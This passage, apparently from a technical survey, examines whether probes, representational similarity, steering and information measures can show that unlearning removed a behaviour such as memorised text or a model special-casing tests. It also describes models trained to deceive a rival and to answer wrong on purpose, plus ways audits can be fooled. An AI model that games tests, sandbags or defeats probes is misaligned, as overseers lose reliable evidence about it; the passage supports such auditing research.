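But there was only one teacher, and it started from different random weights, so its readings don't show how much clean models vary. A better control would be a distilled model that had never memorised the secrets but otherwise had the same history. The probe may also be detecting only that the distilled model still sorts the openings into two groups, without retaining any of the endings. The original model had learned that nine openings led to fixed endings and nine others did not, while the teacher had not learned this distinction. Measuring how quickly the distilled model and the teacher relearn the secrets would help to settle this.

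The probe also misses text memorised in fine-tuning. Rupa and Andy fine-tuned Pythia-70M on one sentence until the model recited it almost perfectly. A probe trained on texts the model had memorised in pretraining scored 0.500 on this sentence at every layer but one, where it scored 0.521. Reward hacking is often learned in a short later phase too, so it may leave a different trace from pretraining, or none that this probe can read.

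### Does the model use what the probe reads?

Rupa and Andy tested whether the direction their probe had found also made Pythia-70M recite memorised text. At layer 4, they replaced each activation vector h with h − (h · w)w, where w is that direction scaled to length 1, to remove the component along w. This cut the gap at that layer from 0.643 to 0.161, but the model still recited the text. The log-probability of memorised text fell by at most 0.116 per token, making each token at most about 11 per cent less probable. Later layers partly rebuilt the trace, so the average gap fell only from 0.323 to 0.193.

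A trace that a probe can read may therefore not be what produces the behaviour, and removing it may leave the behaviour intact. However, the experiment removed only one direction out of 512. It shows that recall doesn't depend on this direction alone, but recall might depend on many directions at once, including this one.

In other experiments, the features a probe uses partly overlap with those the model uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke a truthfulness probe down into separate features of the activations and switched some of them off. Switching off features that mattered to both the probe and the model changed up to 27 per cent of the model's answers, compared with 6 per cent for features that mattered only to the probe and 1 per cent for random features.

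Some probes find a direction that the model uses. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, gave models multiple-choice questions and averaged the differences between their activations on correct and incorrect options. Adding the resulting direction to the activations at a wrong option made Gemma 2 9B choose that option 18.9 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 per cent for random directions.

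A trace can also survive because the model uses it for something else. The networks in Luo and colleagues' grammar experiment could still interpret deleted rules that appeared earlier in a string, and use them to predict what came next, long after they had stopped generating those rules. A linear probe trained only on the kept rules could also read the deleted ones. Recognising a behaviour and producing it can likewise share activations, so a corrected model may keep a readable trace because it can still recognise the behaviour.

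### Readings below chance

Rupa and Andy also used their probe to train models. Their method, probe-geometry alignment, takes the difference between a model's activations on a memorised text and on its paraphrase, projects it onto the probe's direction, and penalises the square of the result. The direction moves during training, so the method refits it every 25 steps on Pythia-70M. An ordinary language-modelling loss protects the model's other abilities.

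After this training, a newly fitted probe misclassified every held-out text at the last layer of Pythia-70M, giving an accuracy of 0.000. A probe that has learned nothing should score about 0.5, and reversing this probe's answers would make them all correct, so an auditor would be wrong to conclude from the score that the training had erased the trace completely.

Rupa and Andy therefore report an orientation-corrected accuracy, which is the larger of the accuracy and one minus the accuracy. This turns 0.000 into 1.000. In the tiny model with nine secrets, it turns 0.189 at layer 4 into 0.811. An auditor who looked only at that model's highest uncorrected score would have seen 0.650, from the input to the first layer, and missed the stronger signal at layer 4.

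The correction also pushes useless probes above 0.5. A probe that guessed by coin toss on seven texts would have an average corrected accuracy of 0.656. One time in eight, it would get at least six of the seven right or at least six wrong, for a corrected accuracy of 0.857 or more. Rupa and Andy therefore compare corrected scores with a null made by shuffling the labels 200 times. For the best score over layers 2 to 6 of Pythia-70M, the 95th percentile of that null is 0.929.

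That is a high threshold. In a second version of the test, the aligned Pythia model scored 0.107 at the last layer, averaged over four training runs, or 0.893 after correction. The threshold would be somewhat lower for a single layer chosen in advance, but with only seven texts, 0.893 is still weak evidence that the trace survived. The probe's scores after ordinary unlearning on this model are also weak evidence. They ranged from 0.857 to 0.929, compared with 0.929 before unlearning.

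Leaving out one text at a time may cause some of the reversal. Suppose that, along some direction, the differences between three memorised texts and their paraphrases are 1, 1 and −2. They average zero, as they might after training that pushes the average difference towards zero. A probe trained on the first two texts learns that memorised texts score higher, which is wrong for the third. A probe trained on the third and either of the others has an average difference of −0.5, so it learns the opposite, which is wrong for the text left out. The probe is wrong every time, even though the texts share no sign of memorisation. Correcting the score to 1.000 would then overstate what an auditor could learn about any other text. Testing the probe on memorised texts that were not used in the alignment would distinguish this effect from a real reversal of the trace.

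A probe can also score below chance because its training labels were ambiguous. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, rewarded Gemma 2 9B for telling an ally the value of a secret bit and telling a rival the opposite. A probe trained to read the true value on ally trials scored an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials. It may have learned to read the rewarded answer instead, which always matches the true value on ally trials and is always its opposite on rival trials. Training on both kinds of trial separated the two labels and raised the AUROC to 1.000, so the low score did not mean that the model had stopped representing the truth.

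The new probe was trained on about twice as many examples, and it may have read a copy of the input, because the prompt stated the bit. The result still shows that a score near zero doesn't mean the information is gone.

Frozen and refitted probes gave very different results in the same game. Under one version of the instructions to Llama 3.1 8B, both probes classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on the same rival trials the frozen probe scored 0.986 and the refitted one 0.080. In a harder version of the game, where the model had to work out the bit, a frozen probe fell to 0.282 while refitted probes reached 1.000. Jayabahu recommends reporting results from both kinds of probe.

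### When a probe finds nothing

A stronger readout may recover information that a linear probe misses. RMU had looked successful when its developers tested it with linear probes. Reisizadeh and colleagues retrained a copy of the model's output layer on the activations of each earlier layer, using 80 per cent of the forgotten questions and answers, and had it write free-form answers to the remaining questions. This decoder recovered much more of the forgotten information than the model's own outputs revealed. For instance, a model unlearned with NPO dated a news event to 2004, while the decoder at layer 28 gave the correct year, 2005.

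These comparisons lack a model that never learned the material, so they don't show how much the decoder would have produced anyway. On TOFU, for instance, the data was split by question rather than by author, so the decoder may have learned about an author from some questions and used that to answer others. Kaleem's method avoids this by keeping all the prompts about a person on the same side of the split.

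Dingeto's readout is meant to distinguish a model that suppresses an answer from one that no longer has it. It ranks the options in a multiple-choice question by how far their activations extend along the direction found earlier. In a model trained to give wrong answers on purpose, the readout picked the right option 85 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for questions the model lacked the knowledge to answer. After unlearning with RMU or NPO, its accuracy fell to the level for those questions. Dingeto therefore classes these methods as erasure, meaning that no prompt, password or trigger brings the knowledge back, but grants that light fine-tuning can restore some of it.

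A low probe reading rules out only the traces that kind of probe can read, even under the stricter test of comparing the model with one that was never taught the behaviour. In Kaleem's larger model, probes separated the models unlearned with RMU and NPO from never-taught ones at only 0.50 to 0.62. For RMU, applying the model's own output layer to its middle layers still found a partial trace, at 0.76, and the gain from relearning separated the model at 0.82. Developers can also train models to defeat probes.

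## Do unchanged internal representations mean the behaviour is still there?

A probe tests the activations for one property chosen in advance, whereas measures of representational similarity compare the activations of two models as a whole. High similarity between a corrected model and the original checkpoint does not show that the correction changed little except the output. A clean reference can also be very similar to the original checkpoint, because most of what the two models represent is unrelated to the behaviour. *Erase at the Core* (2026) compared image classifiers with versions retrained without 100 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The similarity between the original and retrained models was 79 out of 100 for one architecture and 89 for another.

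### How the measures work

The most common measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues proposed for neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). It is high when inputs that lie close together in one model's activations also lie close together in the other's. To calculate it, run the same inputs through both models and record one layer's activations in two tables, X and Y, with a row for each input and a column for each unit. Then subtract each column's average and compute

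CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. Rotating all the activations together, or multiplying them all by the same number, leaves it unchanged.

Suppose a layer has two units. The first is 10 for Python programs and −10 for Java programs, and the second is 1 when the model is about to special-case a test and −1 when it isn't. If the rows of X are the four possible activations, (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1), then XᵀX has 400 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If a correction sets the second unit to zero for every input, giving activations Y, then 400 is the only nonzero entry in YᵀX and YᵀY, and CKA is 400² / (√(400² + 4²) × 400), or 0.99995. CKA stays close to 1 even though the layer has lost all information about special-casing. If both units had been equally strong,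 losing one would have lowered CKA to 0.71.

Xu and colleagues, whose four classes of forgetting came up earlier, add measures based on principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction in which a layer's activations vary most, then the direction of greatest variation at right angles to the first, and so on.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Value if nothing changed |
|---|---|---|
| PCA similarity | cosine of the angle between the two models' first principal components | 1 |
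| PCA shift | movement of the average activation along the original model's first two components | 0 in both directions |
| Mean PCA distance | length of that movement, averaged over the layers | 0 |
| Diagonal Fisher information | for each weight, the squared gradient of the log-probability of the correct output, averaged over inputs | same as before |

If the average activation moves 3 along the first component and 4 along the second, the distance for that layer is 5. CKA would not detect this movement, because it subtracts the averages first. The distance is zero for any change that leaves the average in place. Fisher information measures how strongly the predictions depend on a weight. A weight with gradients of 2 and −4 on two inputs has a Fisher value of (4 + 16) / 2 = 10.

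### Representations before and after relearning

Xu and colleagues made Yi-6B forget abstracts of scientific papers and code from GitHub, and made Qwen-2.5-7B forget mathematics problems. They applied unlearning to either a single batch of data or up to 100 batches in succession, then fine-tuned the model briefly to see what returned. They define four regimes by whether the forgetting was reversible and whether it was catastrophic, meaning that it also badly damaged performance on the retain set.

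Unlearning a single batch was usually reversible and did limited damage. Gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the text being unlearned, lowered Yi-6B's accuracy on that text from 78.9 per cent to between 58.2 and 65.4 per cent, depending on the learning rate. CKA, which measures how similar the internal representations are before and after unlearning, stayed close to 1 throughout. But these models had not forgotten much, so the high similarity may only reflect how little the unlearning did.

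Repeated unlearning gave a wider range of results. In the first four rows below, Yi-6B unlearned 100 batches by gradient ascent. The other four rows show repeated unlearning of other models, three by gradient ascent and one by NPO.

| Model and method | Learning rate | Forget accuracy after unlearning | After relearning | Mean PCA distance after unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
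| Yi-6B, gradient ascent | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 16.8% | 80.8% | 9.6 | 2.1 |
| Yi-6B, gradient ascent | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.1% | 80.0% | 11.5 | 1.4 |
| Yi-6B, gradient ascent | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0% | 79.2% | 31.7 | 2.2 |
| Yi-6B, gradient ascent | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.05% | 2.1% | 133.2 | 104.6 |
| Qwen3-14B, gradient ascent | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 48.4% | 77.0% | 40.4 | 10.6 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, gradient ascent | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0% | 77.2% | 2.6 | 0.5 |
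| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, gradient ascent | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0% | 0.2% | 33.9 | 32.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, NPO | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 20.6% | 43.6% | 1.3 | 1.0 |

At a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, Yi-6B's accuracy on retained text also collapsed, from 65.5 to 6.2 per cent, but relearning restored it to 65.0. The forgetting was therefore catastrophic but reversible. At 3 × 10⁻⁵, accuracy on both kinds of text stayed near zero after relearning. At that rate, CKA fell almost to zero in most layers and did not recover, whereas it recovered at the lower rates. Fisher values in the middle and deep layers fell by several orders of magnitude and also stayed low. Small gradients slow training, so the low Fisher values are compatible with obstruction or general damage as well as removal.

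Qwen-2.5-7B followed a similar pattern on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. After six batches of gradient ascent at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, its score fell from 80.1 per cent to zero, and relearning restored it to 77.8 per cent. After 100 batches at the same rate, relearning recovered none of the lost score.

Xu and colleagues argue that mean PCA distance can predict reversibility before any relearning. In the Yi-6B runs, it separated two models that accuracy did not. The models trained at learning rates of 6 × 10⁻⁶ and 3 × 10⁻⁵ both scored about zero after unlearning, but the first had a distance of 31.7 and recovered, while the second had a distance of 133.2 and did not. Learning rate would have ranked the four runs in the same order, though an auditor may not know it.

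Distance does not reliably predict recovery across models or methods. Yi-6B recovered from a distance of 31.7, but Llama-3-8B-Instruct did not recover from 33.9. The Llama model did recover from a distance of 2.6 after gradient ascent, yet after NPO it had moved only 1.3 and recovered to just 43.6 per cent. The distance depends on the scale of the activations, which differs between models, and it follows only two directions. Xu and colleagues limit their claim to a fixed relearning budget and source of data, and acknowledge that thresholds are hard to set. They did not set a threshold using some models and test it on others, so the measures mostly describe after the fact which runs recovered.

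These experiments also lack a clean reference for judging recovery. The relearning runs in the table used the forgotten text itself, and some ended with higher accuracy than the original checkpoint, so part of their gain must be new learning. The gradient-ascent models that failed to recover also scored near zero on retained text, so their failure may only reflect general damage.

### The seemingly irreversible case

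In the fourth regime, the one developers want, the forgotten material does not return and everything else survives. Xu and colleagues found one candidate by combining gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, using the WAGLE method to confine the changes to the most influential weights. Yi-6B's accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9 to 37.8 per cent and rose only to 46.9 per cent after relearning. In a second run at a higher learning rate, it fell to 27.8 per cent and rose to 31.5 per cent after relearning.

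The first run relearned from retained text, half as much as the forget set, and the second from unrelated text equal in amount to the forget set. Neither used the forgotten text. Xu and colleagues showed how much this choice matters by retraining one model on different kinds and amounts of text. The model was Yi-6B, which gradient ascent at a learning rate of 6 × 10⁻⁶ had reduced to zero.

| Amount of text, as a share of the forget set | Forgotten text | Retained text | Unrelated text |
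|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

This model's forgetting would also have seemed irreversible to anyone who retrained it on a small amount of retained text, although retraining on a tenth of the forgotten text restored most of its accuracy. The model would have passed some tests that need less compute, too. Rounding its weights to 4 bits left accuracy at 0.00 per cent, and putting five forgotten examples in the prompt raised it only to 0.01 per cent.

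The second WAGLE run is stronger evidence of resistance, since the same relative amount of unrelated text raised the ordinary model to 65.7 per cent. But without a run on forgotten text, it's unclear whether either WAGLE model is irreversible. The representation measures don't settle this, because the first WAGLE model had a mean PCA distance of 11.8 on the forget set, almost the same as the 11.5 of a gradient-ascent model that recovered completely. Both WAGLE runs also caused damage beyond the target, with retain accuracy falling by 9.6 points in the first and 14.1 in the second.

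### High similarity without the information

The two-unit example exaggerates a weakness that also appears in real networks. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, a language model, starting with the smallest. They counted a difference as detectable once it exceeded the difference between two models trained from different random starts. CKA detected no difference until they had deleted 97 per cent of the components. By then, a probe's accuracy at judging whether a film review was positive had fallen from 80 to 63 per cent, where guessing gives 50. In a similar test on an image classifier, *Normalized Space Alignment* (2024) put CKA's detection threshold at 99 per cent.

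CKA misses these losses because the weight it gives each direction grows with the square of that direction's variance, as *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) explains. In the two-unit example, the first unit has 100 times the variance of the second, so it has about 10,000 times the influence on CKA. Small changes spread over many directions also barely lower CKA. A bound in *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) implies that if a layer's activations vary along essentially one direction, changing them by a tenth of their overall size lowers CKA by at most about 0.02.

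A behaviour can therefore change almost completely while CKA stays high. *One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026) trained LLaVA, a model that takes text and images, to stop complying with harmful requests written as text. Its compliance with harmful requests in images also fell, from 86 to 1 per cent, although CKA for those images was 0.95. We can't tell from that score whether the training suppressed the behaviour or removed a small part of the representation it depended on.

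Too few inputs can also push CKA up. When a layer has many more units than there are inputs, the ordinary formula tends towards 1 even for unrelated random activations. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes this problem. The LLaVA experiment used a corrected formula. Xu and colleagues give the uncorrected one, so their high values are only meaningful if they used enough inputs.

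### Low similarity without a change in function

CKA can also fall when nothing relevant has changed. Suppose a layer has one unit, whose activation is 1 for half of 1,000 inputs and −1 for the other half. A second model has the same activations except on one input, where its activation is enormous. CKA between the two drops to about 0.001, even though they agree on the other 999 inputs.

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved a general version of this result. If a group of inputs moves far enough in one direction, CKA falls to a limit that is usually low. The movement has no effect on the next layer if that layer's weights are at right angles to it. CKA also falls when two classes move further apart but the same boundary still separates them with the same margin. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity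 bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that adding irrelevant noise lowers CKA too.

Davari and colleagues then trained networks to produce high or low CKA values while barely changing their outputs. So a developer could make a corrected model look very different inside without removing anything. Using another measure may not solve the problem. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes a benchmark that compared how well more than 20 measures matched differences in what models do, and none was consistently the best.

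A better baseline is the variation among models trained without the data to be forgotten. Yong and colleagues retrained ten image classifiers without the forgotten class, using different random seeds. They then measured how similar each unlearned model was to these ten, using activations from the layer just before the output. They kept aside another retrained model as a control, to show how similar a successfully unlearned model should be to the ten.

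| Model | Average CKA with the clean references, forgotten class | Average CKA, retained classes |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained control | 0.800 | 0.926 |
| Original checkpoint | 0.580 | 0.916 |
| SCRUB | 0.517 | 0.819 |
| SSD, which shrinks weights important to the forgotten class | 0.603 | 0.897 |
| Amnesiac, which trains on wrong labels | 0.087 | 0.786 |

The comparison works far better on the forgotten class, where the control and the original checkpoint differ by 0.22, than on the retained classes, where they differ by 0.01. An auditor looking for special-casing should therefore compare activations on coding problems that tend to elicit it rather than on ordinary text.

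None of the three unlearned models matches the control, but that doesn't mean each kept the forgotten class. SCRUB is less similar to the clean references than the original checkpoint is, yet the probe test described earlier could barely distinguish it from a clean reference. Its lower similarity on the retained classes suggests that the training also changed other things. *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* (2026) likewise found that successful unlearning need not bring a model's representations closer to those of a retrained model. Yong and colleagues take a similarity outside the range of the clean references to mean that the model differs detectably from them, but they don't take a similarity within that range as proof of forgetting.

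### Which changes relearning reverses

Xiao and colleagues found the principal components of Llama 3.1 8B's feed-forward activations on the forgotten text and tracked the activations along each one separately through unlearning and relearning. For each component, they calculated a recovery ratio, which is the change reversed by relearning divided by the change made by unlearning. For example, if an activation fell from 10 to 2 during unlearning and rose to 9 during relearning, the ratio would be 7/8, or 0.875.

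Unlearning mostly changed the dominant components, those with the most variance, and relearning often reversed more than 90 per cent of the change there. It reversed much less of the change along the minor components. Xiao and colleagues explain this with a simplified model of training in which

recovered share ≈ 1 − exp(−cσ²T),

where σ² is the variance along a component, T is the number of relearning steps and c is a constant. Suppose one component has 100 times the variance of another. By the time relearning has reversed 99 per cent of the change along the first, it has reversed only 4.5 per cent along the second.

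The same formula predicts that 100 times as many steps would also reverse 99 per cent of the change along the second component, so the formula describes only a delay. Xiao and colleagues also argue that resistance could last, because relearning may never reliably reconstruct the old activations when gradients from different examples cancel, as they tend to along minor components.

Their own method, minor component unlearning, removes the dominant components from the activations before computing the unlearning loss, so training acts mainly on the minor ones. They tested it against an attacker who has the original checkpoint and trains the unlearned model to reproduce the original's activations on part of the forget set. On the held-out cyber-security questions, this attack raised the score of a model unlearned by gradient ascent from 25.2 to 58.6 per cent, about the original score. The score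 of a model unlearned with two earlier techniques rose from 19.1 to 35.8 per cent, but when their method was added to those techniques, the score rose only from 25.8 to 28.7 per cent.

This finding counts against treating high CKA as a sign of reversibility. Relearning is slowest to reverse changes in the directions that CKA weights least, so a model unlearned through such changes could resist relearning and still be almost identical to its original checkpoint by CKA. Large changes along the dominant components would lower CKA more and be easier to undo, provided the training had not broken the model.

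### Restoring a forgotten class by steering

Unlike similarity measures, which only compare activations, steering changes them while the model runs to test whether the missing behaviour comes back. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied steering to an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet-21K. They first fine-tuned the classifier on CIFAR-10 and on Imagenette, then used 12 methods to make it forget birds in the first dataset and petrol pumps in the second.

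They located each class with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation vector as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. The test has four steps.

1. Choose the features whose activity best identifies the forgotten class, 20 for birds and 40 for petrol pumps.
2. Run the same picture through the original and unlearned models, and record each chosen feature's value in both.
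3. Replace the unlearned model's value u with u + 10(o − u), where o is the original's value.
4. Convert the features back into activations, pass them through the unlearned model's remaining layers, and see which class it outputs.

Switching off the chosen features lowered accuracy on the class by 83 to 99 points and changed accuracy on the other classes by at most about half a point, so the features are specific to the class. The table gives the highest accuracy that steering achieved on the forgotten class at any of three layers.

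| Method | Birds, before | Birds, steered | Petrol pumps, before | Petrol pumps, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from the pretrained model | 0.0% | 99.6% | 0.0% | 99.0% |
| Random labels | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 99.8% |
| SCRUB | 6.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 95.9% |
| SalUn, which changes selected weights | 0.0% | 96.3% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| SSD | 1.3% | 48.3% | 0.0% | 38.6% |
| Bad-T, which imitates an incompetent teacher | 9.5% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 7.4% |
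| EU-K, which resets layers | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Steering raised accuracy above 80 per cent on both datasets for eight of the 12 methods. Jang and colleagues conclude that most methods only suppress the class. The retrained model in the first row of the table undermines this conclusion. It started from the same pretrained weights and was fine-tuned without pictures of the forgotten class, yet steering restored the class almost perfectly. The test therefore cannot show that a method left behind something learned in fine-tuning. Jang and colleagues attribute the retrained model's result to features left over from pretraining, which is plausible, but testing that would take a model pretrained without birds.

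The method may also supply the answer, because the replacement values come from the original checkpoint, which can recognise birds, and they differ from picture to picture. Steering also exaggerates these values. If a feature is 2 in the original model and 0 in the unlearned one, steering sets it to 20, so the remaining layers may only have to turn an exaggerated bird signal into the label. Repeating the test with a multiplier of 1, which copies the original value, would show how much the result depends on the exaggeration.

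The result is also ambiguous when steering fails to restore the class. EU-K resets and retrains some layers, so the later layers may no longer respond to the old features even if the earlier ones still produce them. In the Bad-T model, steering reduced accuracy on birds from 9.5 per cent to almost nothing, which suggests steering can disrupt a signal as well as restore one.

### An intervention too small to supply the answer

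In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) used an intervention that could not itself have supplied the missing information. Their small network compresses 16 features into four numbers, then estimates from those numbers how strongly each feature was present. Two of the features, A and B, push the same internal signal in opposite directions. They trained the network to stop estimating B while keeping the compression fixed.

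The final step adds a constant, called a bias, to each feature's score and replaces negative results with zero. Suppose B alone gives a score of 0.5 and A alone gives −0.5. With a bias of −0.8, the results are −0.3 and −1.3, so the output is zero for both and B seems to be forgotten. Changing only the bias, to −0.1, gives 0.4 for B and still gives zero for A, because the two scores already differed before the bias was added.

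In 100 such models, the output for B had an average AUROC of 0.505 after suppression, barely better than chance. Restoring the one old bias raised it to 0.815. The bias is the same for every input, so it carries no information about which inputs contain B and can only expose a ranking that the model already computes. The recovery was partial. At a false-alarm rate of about 1 per cent, the restored output detected only 35.5 per cent of the inputs containing B.

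Samanta and colleagues also tried taking the absolute value of the hidden score. In the example, this gives 0.3 for B and 1.3 for A, so the output for B rises in both cases but is higher when B is absent. The average AUROC was 0.159. Anyone who had tested only inputs containing B would have counted this as a recovery. Jang and colleagues report accuracy only on pictures of the forgotten class. Testing their method on other pictures would be useful, but passing would not prove much, because the original checkpoint already distinguishes pictures that contain birds from those that don't.

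When the compression could change during suppression, B's internal signal shrank to about a hundredth of its former strength, and restoring the old bias no longer worked (AUROC 0.501). A linear probe did little better, at 0.511, but a more flexible probe based on decision trees still reached 0.722, compared with 0.931 before suppression. Some of the signal therefore remained, but it was fragile, since adding a little noise to the activations reduced that probe to chance.

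This loss came mainly from training the other 15 outputs, not from suppressing B's output. When Samanta and colleagues trained only those 15, B's signal still shrank to almost nothing as long as B appeared in the inputs, because it interfered with the other outputs and training reduced it. When they removed B from the inputs, its signal kept its full strength. If language models behave the same way, further training on other tasks might erode a suppressed behaviour, but only on inputs that still activate whatever produces it. The network is tiny and its features are independent of one another, so this possibility still needs to be tested in language models.

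### Steering a disposition

If applying the same intervention to every input restores facts, that is good evidence that the model still stores them, since one fixed adjustment can't contain the birth cities of many people. This reasoning doesn't extend to special-casing, because a clean reference model can special-case too, and steering it in a fixed direction might make it do so even though it was never inclined to. In that case, restoring the habit in a corrected model by steering would show only that the model is able to special-case.

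A fair comparison would apply the same adjustment to the corrected model and to a clean reference, increasing its strength in small steps. If the corrected model began to special-case at a much lower strength, that would be evidence of a residue. The two models would need similar activations, since an adjustment derived from the original checkpoint may suit the corrected model better only because that model shares more training with the checkpoint. A clean reference trained from the same earlier weights would reduce this problem. Adjustments of the same size in random directions would show whether the corrected model is just easier to disturb.

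## Can any measurement taken before relearning guarantee that it will be slow?

None of weight distance, barriers, curvature, probes, CKA or measures of information can guarantee that relearning will be slow. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, published by Rosati and colleagues in October 2026, proves that a model can hold no information about a behaviour and still learn it in a single training update. This is surprising because one would expect a model with no information about a behaviour to take a long time to relearn it.

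### What mutual information measures

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z),

where H(Y) is the entropy of Y, a measure of how uncertain it is, and H(Y | Z) is the average uncertainty that remains once Z is known. If a person is equally likely to come from any of four cities, the entropy is 2 bits. A clue that always settles the city has 2 bits of mutual information with it, a clue that always narrows the four cities to two has 1 bit, and an irrelevant clue has none.

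Researchers apply this measure to unlearning in two ways. One is to quantify how much the weights reveal about the training data. Deeb and Roger count an answer as fully removed only if learning a different answer would not have predictably changed the weights after unlearning. Suppose a developer trains many models, teaches each one a randomly chosen birth city for an invented person, and then unlearns it. Removal is complete if nobody given only the weights can identify the cities more accurately than by chance. According to *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022), Golatkar and colleagues proposed a measure of this kind in 2019, along with an upper bound that is easier to compute. The quantity describes a training process, so nobody can calculate it from a single model. It is zero for a clean reference, because data not used in training can't have influenced the weights.

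The other way is to ask how much information the activations contain about a label, such as whether a program special-cases its tests. This is zero only if no possible probe could do better than chance. Any actual probe gives only a lower bound, since a better one might find more. The two quantities can differ greatly. A clean reference for special-casing has no information about the special-cased training examples, but its activations may contain plenty about the label, because it can recognise a special-cased program.

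Nobody can extract more information about a label from a model's output than the output contains, however they process it. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) uses this principle to limit what a released output can leak. This guarantee does not cover relearning, because relearning adds new training data.

### No information and a single update

Rosati and colleagues use the toy model that returns abx. In their version, x is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the target output is x. The loss is ½(ab − 1)².

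At (a, b) = (0, 1), the output and the hidden value ax are always zero. Reisizadeh and colleagues require true unlearning to make an answer unrecoverable from both the outputs and the hidden activations, and this model meets that standard. Its gradient is −1 for a and 0 for b, so one update with a step size of 1 takes it to (1, 1), where it returns exactly x. The model at (0, 0) also contains no information, but gradient descent never moves it, so the absence of information doesn't determine whether a model will recover in one update or never.

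A model can also learn a behaviour quickly if its weights never depended on any data about it. For example, a model could start at (0, 1) and train only on unrelated material that changes other weights. It would still learn the behaviour in one update, because the input already contains the answer and only one weight has to change. A clean coding model that can already read test files and write conditional statements may be similarly close to learning special-casing.

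A model can also retain all the information and still relearn no faster than one that never had it. Rosati and colleagues show this with a model whose output is its single weight. Suppose the weight starts at zero and one update with a step size of 0.1 moves it towards a secret label, either 1 or −1, so that it becomes 0.1 or −0.1. Fifty further updates towards zero shrink it to about 0.0005 or −0.0005. Its sign still matches the label, so the weight holds the full bit of information. But at a step size of 0.01, the model needs 230 updates to come within 0.1 of the label, the same number as a model that never saw it. Without the fifty later updates, it would need 219.

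### Why rescaling limits any guarantee

Function-preserving rescaling explains why the information a model retains about a behaviour need not determine how fast it relearns that behaviour. Let θ be the list of a model's weights, and let the matrix A turn them into rescaled weights Aθ that give the same outputs. The loss is then unchanged, and the effect on training follows in three steps.

1. Because L(Aθ) = L(θ) for every θ, the chain rule gives Aᵀ∇L(Aθ) = ∇L(θ). The gradient at the rescaled weights is therefore (Aᵀ)⁻¹∇L(θ).
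2. An update with step size η moves the rescaled weights from Aθ to Aθ − η(Aᵀ)⁻¹∇L(θ).
3. Multiplying by A⁻¹ undoes the rescaling and gives θ − ηP∇L(θ), where P = A⁻¹(Aᵀ)⁻¹.

Training the rescaled model is thus equivalent to training the original with its gradient multiplied by P. In the toy model, dividing a by c and multiplying b by c leaves abx unchanged. P then multiplies the gradient for a by c² and divides the gradient for b by c². Changing the learning rate can't generally do the same, because it scales both updates by the same factor.

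This rescaling moves the clean reference from (0, 1) to (0, 3) when c is 3 and to (0, 10) when c is 10. All three models output zero for every input. With 6x as the target and a step size of 0.01, they take about 40, 16 and 1 updates, respectively, to pass ab = 5. A guarantee would have to set a minimum number of updates based on the measured information. That information is the same for all three models, so the minimum can't be more than 1.

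Rosati and colleagues prove that a measurement unchanged by rescaling the weights can't guarantee that relearning will take more updates than the fastest equivalent form of the model needs. In transformers, multiplying the queries by some factor and dividing the keys by the same factor preserves every layer's output, so this limit also covers probes and CKA when they use those outputs. Weight distance, barriers and curvature change under rescaling, but they describe only the current form of the weights. Anyone with access to the weights can change that form before training, as SpecDef does to raise curvature.

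A guarantee is still possible if every equivalent form is slow to relearn. The toy model at (0, 0) stays there whatever c is, so plain gradient descent will never teach it the behaviour. Even this guarantee depends on the training method, since adding a little noise to both weights would let the model learn. The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent, so Adam, a common optimiser that adjusts each weight's step according to its past gradients, needs a separate analysis.

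Fast relearning is easier to guarantee than slow relearning. In the toy model, the squared length of the gradient is 2(a² + b²) times the loss. As long as a² + b² stays above some positive minimum, each sufficiently small update removes at least a fixed share of the loss. Rosati and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Guaranteeing slow relearning would require a limit on progress throughout training, which the initial gradient can't provide because the gradient changes as the weights move.

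They also tested the effect of scale on a larger model, Pythia-160M. They froze it and added a small classifier for news topics. The part they trained started at zero, so the classifier's representation contained no information about the topic. They then multiplied that part's input by a factor s.

| Scale s | Median updates to 70% accuracy | Learning rate that would match s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
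| 0.125 | 11 | 6.4 |
| 0.05 | 51 | 40 |
| 0.02 | 306 | 250 |
| 0.01 | more than 500 | 1,000 |

All the runs used a learning rate of 0.1. They trained only one block of weights, so here a higher learning rate could exactly cancel the effect of scale. But an auditor trying ordinary learning rates would never try one near 250, and might conclude that the smaller-scale classifiers resist learning.

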